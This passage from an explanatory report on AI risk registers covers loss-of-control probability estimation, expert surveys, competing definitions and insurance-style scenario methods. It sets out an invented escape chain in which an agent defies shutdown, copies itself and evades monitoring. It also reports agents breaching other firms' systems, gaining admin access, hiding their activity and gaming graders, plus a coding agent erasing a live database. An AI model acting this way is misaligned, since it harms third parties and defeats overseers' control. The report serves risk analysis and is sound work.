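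A company cannot always decline, because it has to either deploy the agent or not. When the two ends of a probability range lead to different decisions, it needs a further rule for choosing between them. Often both ends lead to the same decision. For example, the whole range from 2% to 30% is above the 0.2% at which the €2 million safeguard is worth buying, so the company can buy it without settling on a single probability.

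The ends of the range are also judgements, and a sceptic may ask why the upper end is 30% rather than 35%. Precision matters less here because the company would buy the safeguard either way. A worse problem is that an assessor can always avoid criticism by writing 0 to 100%, a range that no evidence will contradict and nobody can use. Assessors need a method for reaching narrower ranges.

### Breaking the harm into steps

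One way to estimate the probability of loss of control is to divide it into parts that people know more about. Probabilistic risk assessment does this by listing the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimating the probability of each event and combining them. The method gained prominence in the Apollo space programme. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate how likely various sequences are to damage a reactor's core, and where a safety measure would help most. Severe reactor accidents are rare, but pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures.

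*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the method for general-purpose AI. Assessors start from features of the system, such as its capabilities, specialist knowledge and available tools. They trace causal chains from these features to harm in society, breaking complicated scenarios into smaller parts. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. Theory and testing inform each other. For example, assessors might use analysis to identify ways a system could reach sensitive data without permission, then test which ones work. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

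For loss of control, one simple (and invented) chain might have five steps:

1. An AI agent acts against a shutdown order.
2. It manages to copy itself to an outside machine.
3. The company's monitoring software misses the copy.
4. The operators cannot find and disable the copy once they learn of it.
5. Nobody else, such as the owner of the machine, can stop it either.

Multiplying the five probabilities is valid even if the steps influence one another, as long as each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. This condition is easy to overlook. A company may know how often its monitoring catches ordinary copying, but step 3 concerns an agent that has already defied an order and got past other defences. Monitoring may catch copying by such an agent far less often.

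Suppose an assessor judges that each of five steps leading to loss of control has a probability between 10% and 50%. If every step is at 10%, the product is 0.001%. If every step is at 50%, it is about 3.1%. These results differ by a factor of more than 3,000, although the range for each step spans only a factor of five.

Many analysts would instead run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each step and multiplies them. The result then depends on how the draws relate to one another:

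| Treatment of the five estimates | Resulting probability |
|---|---|
| Any combination of values from 10% to 50% | 0.001% to 3.1% |
| Independent draws, each value equally likely (middle 90% of results) | About 0.03% to 0.7% |
| All five move up and down together (middle 90% of results) | About 0.002% to 2.5% |

Independent draws give a much narrower interval because a high value at one step is usually offset by a low value at another. That is reasonable if the assessor's errors are unrelated. But someone who underestimates the agent's capability will probably set the values too low at all five steps, in which case assuming independence has removed most of the uncertainty from the result.

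AI also fits the method less well than a reactor does. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an engineer can divide a power network into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet take a neural network apart in this way. An AI system may also fail in ways its assessors never listed, including by finding a way round its safeguards, and its behaviour may change when developers retrain it. For these reasons Wisakanto and colleagues want broad bands rather than the precise probabilities an insurer could calculate from past losses.

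### The 12.8% estimate

A preprint posted in June 2026 gives a much more precise estimate, putting the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. The preprint is, to its authors' knowledge, the first public assessment to quantify this event fully with a bow-tie diagram.

The model has six threats on the left of the diagram. Each threat has a probability of arising and two or three barriers, and each barrier has a probability of failing. For example, deceptive alignment arises with a probability of 20%. It leads to loss of control only if training to accept correction fails (60%), monitoring fails (50%) and alignment techniques fail (45%). Multiplying the four figures gives 2.7%. The same calculation for all six threats, using the preprint's best guesses, looks like this:

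| Threat | Probability of arising | All barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Seeking power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Permanent lock-in of wrong values | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Subverted shutdown mechanisms | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Malicious use of an aligned AI | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

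Before rounding, the contributions add up to 12.4%. The authors then gave every input a low, a most likely and a high value, and ran 1,000 rounds of random draws, which produced the median of 12.8%.

The model's inputs are weak. The paper takes them from books, surveys and reports, and repeatedly states in its notes that it found no direct quotation for a range and inferred it. It puts the chance that containment fails at 60%, based partly on a forum page about role-playing games in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to release it. For power-seeking, it infers 18% from a survey in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of extinction. The paper presents its final result as consistent with expert estimates, but expert estimates were among the model's inputs, so the agreement does little to confirm the result.

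The published interval is narrow mainly because the simulation draws each input independently, so that errors cancel, as they did with the five steps. Its width has little to do with how much anybody knows, and more rounds would not increase it. If the inputs keep the same distributions but move up and down together, the middle 90% of results runs from roughly 6% to 24%. The model gives about 4% if every input takes its low value and about 30% if every input takes its high value.

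In the preprint's own sensitivity test, changing only the six starting probabilities moved the result from 8.2% at their low values to 17.9% at their high values. Both figures are well outside the 90% interval. The preprint acknowledges that barriers could fail together and that its model does not capture this, but it still treats the narrow interval as a sign of robustness.

Independence is particularly hard to defend because the same barrier protects against several threats. Alignment techniques appear in three of the six paths, and so do limits on computing power. If alignment techniques work badly against one threat, they will probably work badly against the others.

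Adding up the six contributions errs in the other direction because it assumes that the threats never overlap. A deceptive system might also seek power and disable its off switch, and the sum would count that one disaster three times. A fifth of the total comes from people misusing an aligned AI. Such an AI may obey its user perfectly, so whether this misuse counts as loss of control depends on a disputed definition.

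The interval also does not account for unlisted paths or for the possibility that a bow-tie with fixed barriers is the wrong model for a system that learns.

An organisation should be especially careful about copying the preprint's severity score into a register. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if control is lost, and concludes that later safeguards would contain most of the damage. But its formula already multiplies every consequence by the probability of losing control. Without that factor, its best guesses add up to about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum because the formula sums six separate consequences. A register that multiplied the 12.8% probability of losing control by 1.85 would count that probability twice.

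The model is more useful than its headline figure because its inputs are visible. A reader who thinks deceptive alignment is twice as likely can change its probability from 20% to 40%, which raises the total from 12.4% to 15.1%. Two people who disagree about the total can find out which input they disagree on.

### What a panel of 272 experts estimated

Another approach is to ask many specialists. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

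The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk over five years, to September 2030. The experts rated severity only for the risks they claimed to know about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

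Saeri and colleagues mention that the International AI Safety Report lists catastrophic loss of control among the threats from AI, but none of the 24 categories has that name. The closest is AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. The 125 panellists who claimed expertise on this category gave it, on average, about a 17% chance of catastrophic harm if present practices continue, and 9% with pragmatic measures. For dangerous capabilities, the category with the highest average, the figures were 21.5% and 12%. Under present practices, 18 of the 24 categories averaged at least 10%.

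Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the panel's average of 21.5%. The interval describes how precisely the study measured that average, not the range of expert opinion, which must have been far wider. If all 120 people who claimed expertise on dangerous capabilities answered, and the interval came from resampling their answers in the usual way, its width implies that those answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points.

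A hypothetical panel in which four fifths answered 9% and one fifth answered 71% would have about the same average and spread as the real one, though nobody on it would believe the average. A register that recorded only 21.5% would omit that panel's most important finding, that a minority thinks catastrophe more likely than not. The actual answers may have followed a different pattern, but Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They agreed much more closely about the typical level of harm, which they put around the middle of the scale.

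The panel may also have been more worried than other experts would be, because its members volunteered for a survey about AI risks and answered on their own specialities. Saeri and colleagues cite research on long-range forecasting which found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. But one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths, so part of the gap between the tournament figures and the panel's comes from the definition. Saeri and colleagues treat their percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

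### Why the estimates differ

Missing data explain part of the spread in experts' estimates. Saeri and colleagues observe that estimates for cybercrime can draw on a historical record, while experts disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical base rates. If missing data explained the whole spread, experts would converge as evidence accumulated.

The experts' written reasons suggest that they also have different models of how the harm would happen. One expert extrapolated from tests of how long a task AI can complete, and expected that by 2030 systems would reliably do work that takes a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. That would let a misaligned agent mount a sustained cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Another expected a growing number of narrow systems, each pursuing a limited objective such as profit or user engagement, and therefore many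 smaller harms instead of one disaster. Both can accept the same test results without changing their estimates. The experts still disagreed about catastrophic outcomes after three rounds of reading each other's arguments.

The probability an expert gives also depends on definitions. Some panellists denied that AI has goals at all. Another replied by citing a coding agent that deleted a table in a company's live database while carrying out its own list of subtasks, and counted this as an AI goal in conflict with a human one. These experts may agree entirely about what software will do by 2030 and still give different probabilities, because they are answering different questions.

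The word "catastrophic" had the same problem. It covered both a financial loss of $100 billion and the end of humanity, so an average of 17% could come mostly from expensive failures far less serious than extinction. The scale also had no level for a loss of $50 billion, because "severe" losses stopped at $10 billion and catastrophic ones began at $100 billion.

The study cannot show how much of the spread comes from data, models or definitions. Definitions are the easiest to fix. Researchers could ask the same experts how likely one precise event is by a given date, such as operators failing to stop an agent within a day of ordering it to shut down. Any remaining disagreement would be about how likely the event is, not what it means. They could then ask for the probability of each step leading to that event. If the experts agree on four steps but disagree on whether monitoring would miss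 a copy of the agent, the company knows to test its monitoring.

Waiting alone will not settle much. An expert who gave a 17% probability of catastrophe by September 2030 considered it 83% likely that none would happen, and a forecaster who gave 0.35% considered this 99.65% likely. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the forecaster's estimate by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. Tests of individual steps can provide stronger evidence much sooner.

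How much a test narrows the range depends on how well it works. Suppose experts put the chance that an agent has a hidden aim anywhere from 10% to 90%, and a test passes every agent without a hidden aim but only 10% of agents with one. If the agent passes, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, lowers the range to about 1% to 47%. But an expert who thinks a deceptive agent would recognise the test might put such an agent's chance of passing at 95%, which would leave the range almost unchanged, at about 10% to 90%.

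The dispute is then about the test rather than the agent, and the test is easier to study. Developers could train hidden aims into some models and count how often testers miss them. That would give the test a miss rate like the content filter's, although planted aims may be easier to find than those that arose by accident.

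## Disagreement over what counts as loss of control or a misaligned goal

A test for hidden aims has a miss rate only if testers agree on what they are looking for. The content filter's developer settled this by writing the prohibition. Nobody has similar authority to define "loss of control" or "misaligned goal". Lawmakers and researchers define both terms in different ways, so an event may be a loss of control under one definition but not under another.

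In Stirling's sense, disagreement over harm is ambiguity if it can persist after the event, as it did after the pollen had reached the organic field. Disagreement over loss of control has persisted in the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents being tested had entered other organisations' computer systems. People who largely agreed on what had happened still disagreed about whether anyone had lost control.

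### Five definitions of loss of control

One of the widest definitions is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". How much this covers depends on what "reliably direct" means. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that existing systems arguably fail this standard already. Their examples are a model that cheats to get a high test score and a coding agent that erased a live database after its user told it to change nothing.

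Other parts of the code narrow that reading. In cases of doubt, developers should interpret its list of risks in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. That definition involves a significant effect on the EU market that can spread at scale, so one erased database is unlikely to qualify. An engineer who reads only the code's definition and a lawyer who reads the whole code could therefore disagree about whether the erasure counts.

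The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, uses a stricter definition. It requires AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The database case doesn't meet this definition because its owners regained control easily. Stix and colleagues note that the wording left open whether loss of control includes cases where recovery is possible but extremely expensive. The 2026 edition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes, includes such cases.

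The *International AI Safety Report* also separates active from passive loss of control. In the active form, a system behaves in ways that undermine human control, whether or not somebody designed or instructed it to. In the passive form, people hand important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly. For example, a benefits agency might let a model decide every claim until no official understood how it did so. The agency could still switch the model off, but it would have no staff left who could decide the claims themselves.

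In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define loss of control from the developer's point of view. It occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. In their view, a controllable system applies common sense to its instructions or works out what people meant by them. They do not require literal obedience, which no system can guarantee, since it cannot fully obey the order "disobey me". They also exclude systems that people have left to act on their own judgement, so the benefits agency falls outside their definition. Their study of the evidence is narrower still and covers only systems that seek power without anyone having intended it.

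*California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report certain incidents, including "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", but does not define loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" if this could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. A model that evaded its developer and posed such a risk would qualify even if it obeyed its user, but an agent that locked its developer out for a month without hurting anyone or destroying much property would not.

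Stix and colleagues propose degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of losing control, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then distinguished three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
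- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, which is the US government's 2011 threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation. All 12 scenarios cost at least $30 billion, so none is a deviation. They meant to measure severity and persistence separately but used the same dollar estimate for both, so readers cannot tell from their chart whether a scenario is a disaster that ends quickly or a lesser harm that nobody can stop.

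Measuring harm in dollars can also give strange results. The top of the scale is human extinction, valued at $550 trillion, or less than $70,000 per person. Suppose an agent running a chemical plant ignores an order to stop and kills 60 people before operators cut its power. The deaths amount to about $4 million of damage at that value per person, and $780 million at $13 million each, roughly the value the US Department of Transportation uses. The event is a deviation at either value, although it exceeds California's threshold of 50 casualties. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic impact may not be the perfect measure and that their boundaries are inexact.

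The definitions give different answers for the chemical plant and for three other cases:

| Case | European Commission | *International AI Safety Report* | Uuk and colleagues | State of California | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent erases one database | Yes on the wording, probably not at that scale | No | Yes | No | Deviation |
| Benefits agency cannot do without its model | Arguable | Yes, in the passive form, if there is no way back | No | No | Left out |
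| Plant agent kills 60 people before operators stop it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Deviation |
| Agent escapes for good on a user's orders, harming nobody | Yes | Yes, in the active form | Yes, but outside their study | No | Depends on the cost |

More evidence would not remove these differences, because each row already specifies what happened.

### Whose intention is the standard?

Whether a goal is misaligned depends on whose intentions it is compared with. Uuk and colleagues call a system aligned with a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, so the same system can be aligned with its developer and misaligned with its user. They give the example of a model that refuses a user's instruction because of how the developer trained it, which leaves the user with less control but gives the developer the control it wanted. A companion app that keeps lonely people talking late into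 the night may also be doing what its developer intended.

The European Commission's code lists misalignment with human intent separately from misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights. Intent and values can conflict: if a landlord tells an agent to reject applicants with foreign names, the agent violates the applicants' rights by complying and defies the landlord's intent by refusing. A reviewer cannot tell from an entry called "misaligned goal" which of these is the failure.

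A definition of loss of control may be ambiguous even when it names the people whose intentions count. Stix and colleagues quote a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal whose definition includes a system pursuing goals other than those intended by "human designers or operators". If the designer and the operator want incompatible things, whatever the system does will conflict with the goals of at least one of them.

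### When does behaviour show a goal?

People also disagree about whether a system has goals at all. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, an observer could not have known whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the location, because both goals would have produced the same behaviour. Moving the coin ruled it out as the goal, but the agent may have learned only a route, without having the location as a goal.

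The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well. By this standard, even a thermostat has a very simple goal, and the coin agent has one if assuming it is trying to reach that spot correctly predicts what it does in new surroundings. Others want evidence that the model represents the goal internally and that this representation guides its actions. The same problem arises with deception, where Uuk and colleagues caution that apparently deceptive models may have been pursuing a goal or only matching patterns under artificial prompts.

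Experiments can settle part of this dispute. Testers can repeatedly block the system's route to a suspected goal and see whether it finds another. If it keeps finding new routes to the same result, the goal is a good explanation of its behaviour. If it keeps trying the blocked route, habit is a better one. But no number of such tests will persuade someone who thinks a goal requires conscious desire. The tests address uncertainty about how the system behaves, not ambiguity about the word "goal", which a register can often avoid by describing the behaviour instead.

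The right remedy depends on the cause of the behaviour. In reward hacking, the reward doesn't match what the developer wanted, and the system exploits the gap. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward may be correct, but the system learns a different goal that coincides with it during training. For example, a system trained to collect a coin that is always in the same place may learn to go to that place instead. Reward hacking calls for a better reward, while goal misgeneralisation calls for more varied training, such as moving the coin around. If a register records both as "misaligned goal", engineers may fix the wrong thing.

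### The incidents of July 2026

The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could solve cybersecurity tasks, some of which were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents should have worked separately in an isolated environment, but they began communicating with one another, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them cooperated in the break-in. Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure.

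The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three other organisations during tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* reports that a configuration error had let the models reach real systems, which they treated as part of the exercise. Some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails in both companies' tests.

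The developers and outside experts described these events very differently:

- OpenAI called the break-in a "significant security incident". In a technical report in August, it described the models' actions as unintended and a byproduct of their attempts to solve the evaluations. It has also called the incident a "warning shot".
- Hugging Face said that an autonomous system of AI agents had driven the intrusion from start to finish, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*.
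- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that OpenAI's agents had "essentially acted as a fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task.
- The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and that OpenAI had lost control of much of its own computing infrastructure.
- The Infosecurity Magazine article takes the opposite view, that neither company's system became uncontrollable and both pursued the objectives they had been given. It cites Salvatore Stolfo's observation that none of the models "went rogue".

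The formal definitions do not settle the argument:

| Definition | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes on the wording, since testers could not reliably direct them | Arguable, since the models did the kind of task they had been set, on the wrong systems |
| *International AI Safety Report* | No, since OpenAI regained control | No, since Anthropic did too |
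| Uuk and colleagues | Yes, since the developer neither predicted nor steered the attack | Arguable, since the test environment was at fault |
| State of California | Possibly, under a clause on deception | No, unless somebody was injured or the losses were enormous |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation, if losses stayed below $1.4 billion | Deviation, on the same condition |

Whether California's law required OpenAI to report the incident is the hardest question to settle. The published accounts mention no deaths or injuries, so the clause on loss of control does not apply. But developers must also report a model that uses deception to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents explored ways of altering or concealing their activity, according to The Indian Express. The law exempts deception in "an evaluation designed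 to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its evaluation to test hacking rather than deception of OpenAI, so the exemption may not cover it. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the exemption applies and how much the incident raised the risk of catastrophe.

Some of these answers depend on missing facts. For example, a reliable estimate of Hugging Face's losses would show whether the event was a deviation. But no further fact about July could reconcile the European Commission's wording on loss of control with that of the *International AI Safety Report*. The Commission's wording requires only that humans could not reliably direct the agents, while the report's also requires that there was no clear way to regain control.

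Russell and the Infosecurity Magazine article are also partly discussing different things. Russell is describing OpenAI's control over its computers, while the article is about whether the models themselves had become uncontrollable. A company may be able to shut down every agent it runs and still lose control of its servers for days, because it does not know what the agents are doing and so does not know that it needs to shut them down. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do.

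People also disagreed about the agents' goals. OpenAI's August description suggests that the agents were trying to solve the tasks, in which case their goal was the assigned one and only their methods were unacceptable. But some agents tried to interfere with the scoring, which does nothing to solve a task. The New Indian Express article concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automated grader worked, so that they could cheat it more convincingly. That fits a goal of scoring well better than a goal of solving the tasks. Amodei's description adds a third possibility, loyalty to the group, but agents that each sought a high score might also cooperate if doing so raised their scores.

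The evidence therefore counts against the claim that OpenAI's agents simply pursued their assigned objective, unless "objective" means whatever earned a high score. The claim is more plausible for Anthropic's models, which apparently treated the real systems as legitimate targets. People who agree that OpenAI's agents were seeking a high score could still disagree about whether that goal was misaligned, because OpenAI did not intend the agents to cheat but its scoring may have rewarded cheating. The New Indian Express article describes a public debate that alternates between "went rogue" and "only did what they were rewarded for", and finds both views limited.

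### Can a register simply choose a definition?

An organisation could respond to this disagreement by choosing one definition, writing it at the top of its register and applying it to every entry. Other safety-critical industries record incidents without sharing a definition. According to Stix and colleagues, loss of control can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path in aviation, or the disappearance of licensed radioactive material in nuclear regulation.

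*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* takes this approach. It adopts the 2026 definition from the *International AI Safety Report*, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible, to reserve a special kind of emergency response for catastrophes. But responders cannot know in the first hour how hard recovery will be. They have to predict whether the event will meet the definition, which brings back the uncertainty the definition was supposed to reduce.

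Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes a definition that is easier to apply during an event. Control has failed when the accountable people cannot, within the time the mission requires, prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside a system's authorised scope. The definition does not require proof of what the system intended. An organisation still has to decide which actions are consequential and how much time it has, but it can do so in advance. By this standard, control failed at OpenAI in July, because the break-in had ended before OpenAI detected anything suspicious.

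A fixed definition, whichever is chosen, makes counts consistent. For example, the article reports that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers. The rate of loss of control is about 8% if every unsanctioned action counts, but zero if control must be extremely costly or impossible to regain. A register that switched from the first definition to the second would show a large improvement when nothing had changed.

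A shared vocabulary can also end disputes that are only about words. Russell and the Infosecurity Magazine author might both accept that OpenAI's agents acted outside their authorisation for days and that OpenAI later regained control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work by Stix and colleagues, recommends that laws and policies distinguish the three degrees, arguing that treating them alike risks overreacting to minor failures and preparing too little for serious crises.

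But harms that a definition leaves out can still be important. If OpenAI's register used the definition from the *International AI Safety Report*, it would record no losses of control for July, even though Hugging Face had to rebuild a third of its infrastructure. Hugging Face never had control over OpenAI's agents. The control that mattered to it was over its own servers, and a definition centred on the developer leaves that out.

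Researchers often exclude cases from their definitions for reasons that have little to do with how much harm those cases cause. Stix and colleagues leave out the gradual disempowerment of people because it is too uncertain for their method, and Uuk and colleagues leave out delegated control because it raises different safety problems. These limits are sensible for a study, but a company that copies either definition into its risk register also copies the exclusion. Its managers may then read the missing entry as evidence that they don't need to worry about the excluded cases.

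An AI developer could record cases that its definition excludes under other headings, such as security incidents or harm to third parties. That works well if those entries have owners and receive the same attention. Somebody still has to decide how serious each case is, and the people affected may disagree whichever definition the developer chooses. For example, the developer may regard a break-in that it stopped as a useful warning, while the company whose servers were damaged regards it as a serious harm.

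## Harms that nobody has yet listed

A company that leaves gradual disempowerment out of its register knows what it has omitted, but it cannot know this about a harm nobody has thought of. An earlier UK edition of the hazard log procedure covers any accident that could conceivably happen, but people can log only the accidents that someone has thought of.

Ignorance, in Stirling's sense, can therefore apply to a whole register as well as to a single entry. The misaligned-goal entry describes a poorly understood harm, but it has an owner and some known examples, and an assessor can add a note that a model may have objectives nobody has looked for. An assessor can't do this for a harm that nobody has imagined, because it has no entry. CFC damage to the ozone layer was once such a harm.

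Missing entries also make totals too low. If a company adds up the expected losses in its register and compares the sum with a limit, every missing entry counts as zero. Even if all the listed figures are right, the sum is only a minimum, and the company cannot tell how much higher the true figure is.

Whether a register lists a harm depends partly on how broadly its entries are worded. Suppose that in early 2026 a developer's register had an entry for an agent escaping from its test environment, but nobody there had thought of hundreds of agents cooperating to escape. The entry would have covered a break-in like the one in July, but staff would probably have checked only the barriers around a single agent. An entry that read "AI causes serious harm" would cover every possible surprise but wouldn't help anyone prepare. An entry is useful once it is specific enough for someone to look for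 the harm or guard against it.

Some gaps are probably easy to fill. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems.

### Unimagined, imagined and observed events

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find unlisted catastrophes and estimate their cost. It divides catastrophic events into three sets. Observed events have happened, such as a cyberattack that spreads around the world. Imagined events have not happened, but somebody has described them, such as a terrorist using AI to design a nerve agent. The remaining events are, as the paper puts it, known to God alone, so nobody can give an example.

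Carpenter and colleagues assume that people never forget an event once they have imagined or observed it, so events move between these sets in only one direction. Somebody may imagine an event before it happens, or it may happen without anyone having imagined it. The assumption is optimistic for a risk register, because staff leave and old entries get closed. If every event has some chance of happening, they will all eventually happen, but people would have to suffer each catastrophe to learn of it. Writing scenarios is meant to reveal some of them sooner.

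Relying on history alone leads to what the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. American insurers made this mistake with terrorism. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they normally covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). The attacks caused insured losses of about $60 billion in today's money.

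### The loss model

Carpenter and colleagues begin with a simple model from insurance, the compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Σ Zᵢ, for i from 1 to N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes in a period of length t, and Zᵢ is the loss from catastrophe number i. The sign Σ means "add up", and X(t) is the total loss over the period. If three catastrophes in ten years cost €20 million, €100 million and €30 million, N(10) is 3 and X(10) is €150 million.

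Nobody knows in advance how many catastrophes will occur or how large the loss from each will be, so the model treats both as random. Catastrophes occur at a constant average rate, λ, and one catastrophe does not change the chance of another. The losses are independent of one another and have a mean of ξ, so the expected total loss over a period of length t is λ × ξ × t.

Carpenter and colleagues later add a gradual trend and small random movements to the model, but they deliberately leave these out of the estimation, which covers only sudden jumps. Their method is therefore of little use for estimating harms that build up slowly, such as those from people handing more and more decisions to AI. They also acknowledge that real catastrophes may cluster, for example when attackers exploit a newly discovered weakness several times.

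### From a scenario to an estimate

Before anyone can estimate the mean loss from a kind of event, they need some idea of what the event is. Dark speculation supplies this by having one group write scenarios and another group estimate them. The second group consists of underwriters, who decide what an insurer will cover and at what price. Each round has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or a government body, writes a detailed catastrophe scenario.
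2. Underwriters estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for catastrophes that have actually occurred.
4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and observed events.
5. It publishes the scenario and the revised figures.
6. It writes another scenario, and the process repeats.

A scenario specifies who acts (people, machines or nature), what they do, in what order and in what setting. Carpenter and colleagues also want it to include a point where a different action would have prevented the loss, because this suggests a safeguard.

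An invented scenario for the loss-of-control entry might begin on a Monday, when a company orders a coding agent to shut down. The agent has already copied itself to a rented server, paid for from an account the company gave it for other work. By the time staff find the copy on Thursday, it has disabled the booking systems of three airlines. A spending limit on the account might have prevented this, so the company can learn of a possible safeguard from the scenario before anybody estimates a probability.

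### What an estimate from past events misses

Carpenter and colleagues call their result the process-knowable risk estimate because it includes only what the process can reveal. They multiply frequency by mean loss for the observed events, do the same for the imagined ones, and add the two.

Suppose that a group of imagined catastrophes would together occur 0.2 times a year, or once every five years on average, with a mean loss of €50 million. The expected annual loss is 0.2 × 50 = €10 million. None has happened yet. An analyst who never takes part in the exercise may still notice some of these kinds of event, perhaps by reading the news. Carpenter and colleagues write π for the share that such an analyst notices. If π is one half, and the different kinds are equally frequent and costly, three analysts would report the following:

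| Analyst | Kinds of event included | Events a year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses past events alone | None | 0 | €0 |
| Notices half of the imagined kinds | Half | 0.1 | €5 million |
| Uses scenarios and underwriting | All | 0.2 | €10 million |

The second analyst's error is (π − 1) × λ × ξ, or −0.5 × 0.2 × 50 = −€5 million. This analyst has the right mean loss per event but half the true frequency, and also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year. A quiet period would not reveal the mistake, since at 0.2 events a year there is about a 14% chance that ten years will pass without an event.

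The formula measures how far the analyst falls short of the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues assume that errors in the underwriters' loss figures average out to zero, and that an analyst who does not speculate can never estimate the imagined losses better than one who does. Under these assumptions, the analyst who speculates will almost inevitably score better. But if the true figure is €10 million and the underwriters overestimate the frequency threefold, they will report €30 million, and the analyst who reported €5 million will be closer to the truth. All three analysts also leave out everything still unimagined.

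### The terrorism insurance exercise

The proposal is modelled on an exercise that the US Treasury already runs. Insurers stopped offering terrorism cover after the attacks of 2001, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires them to offer it to businesses. If losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year, the Treasury pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible, then recovers some or all of the money through surcharges on later premiums.

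Congress meant the programme to last three years but has extended it four times, and it now expires at the end of 2027. By late September 2026 both chambers had approved another seven years but had not reconciled their bills (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026).

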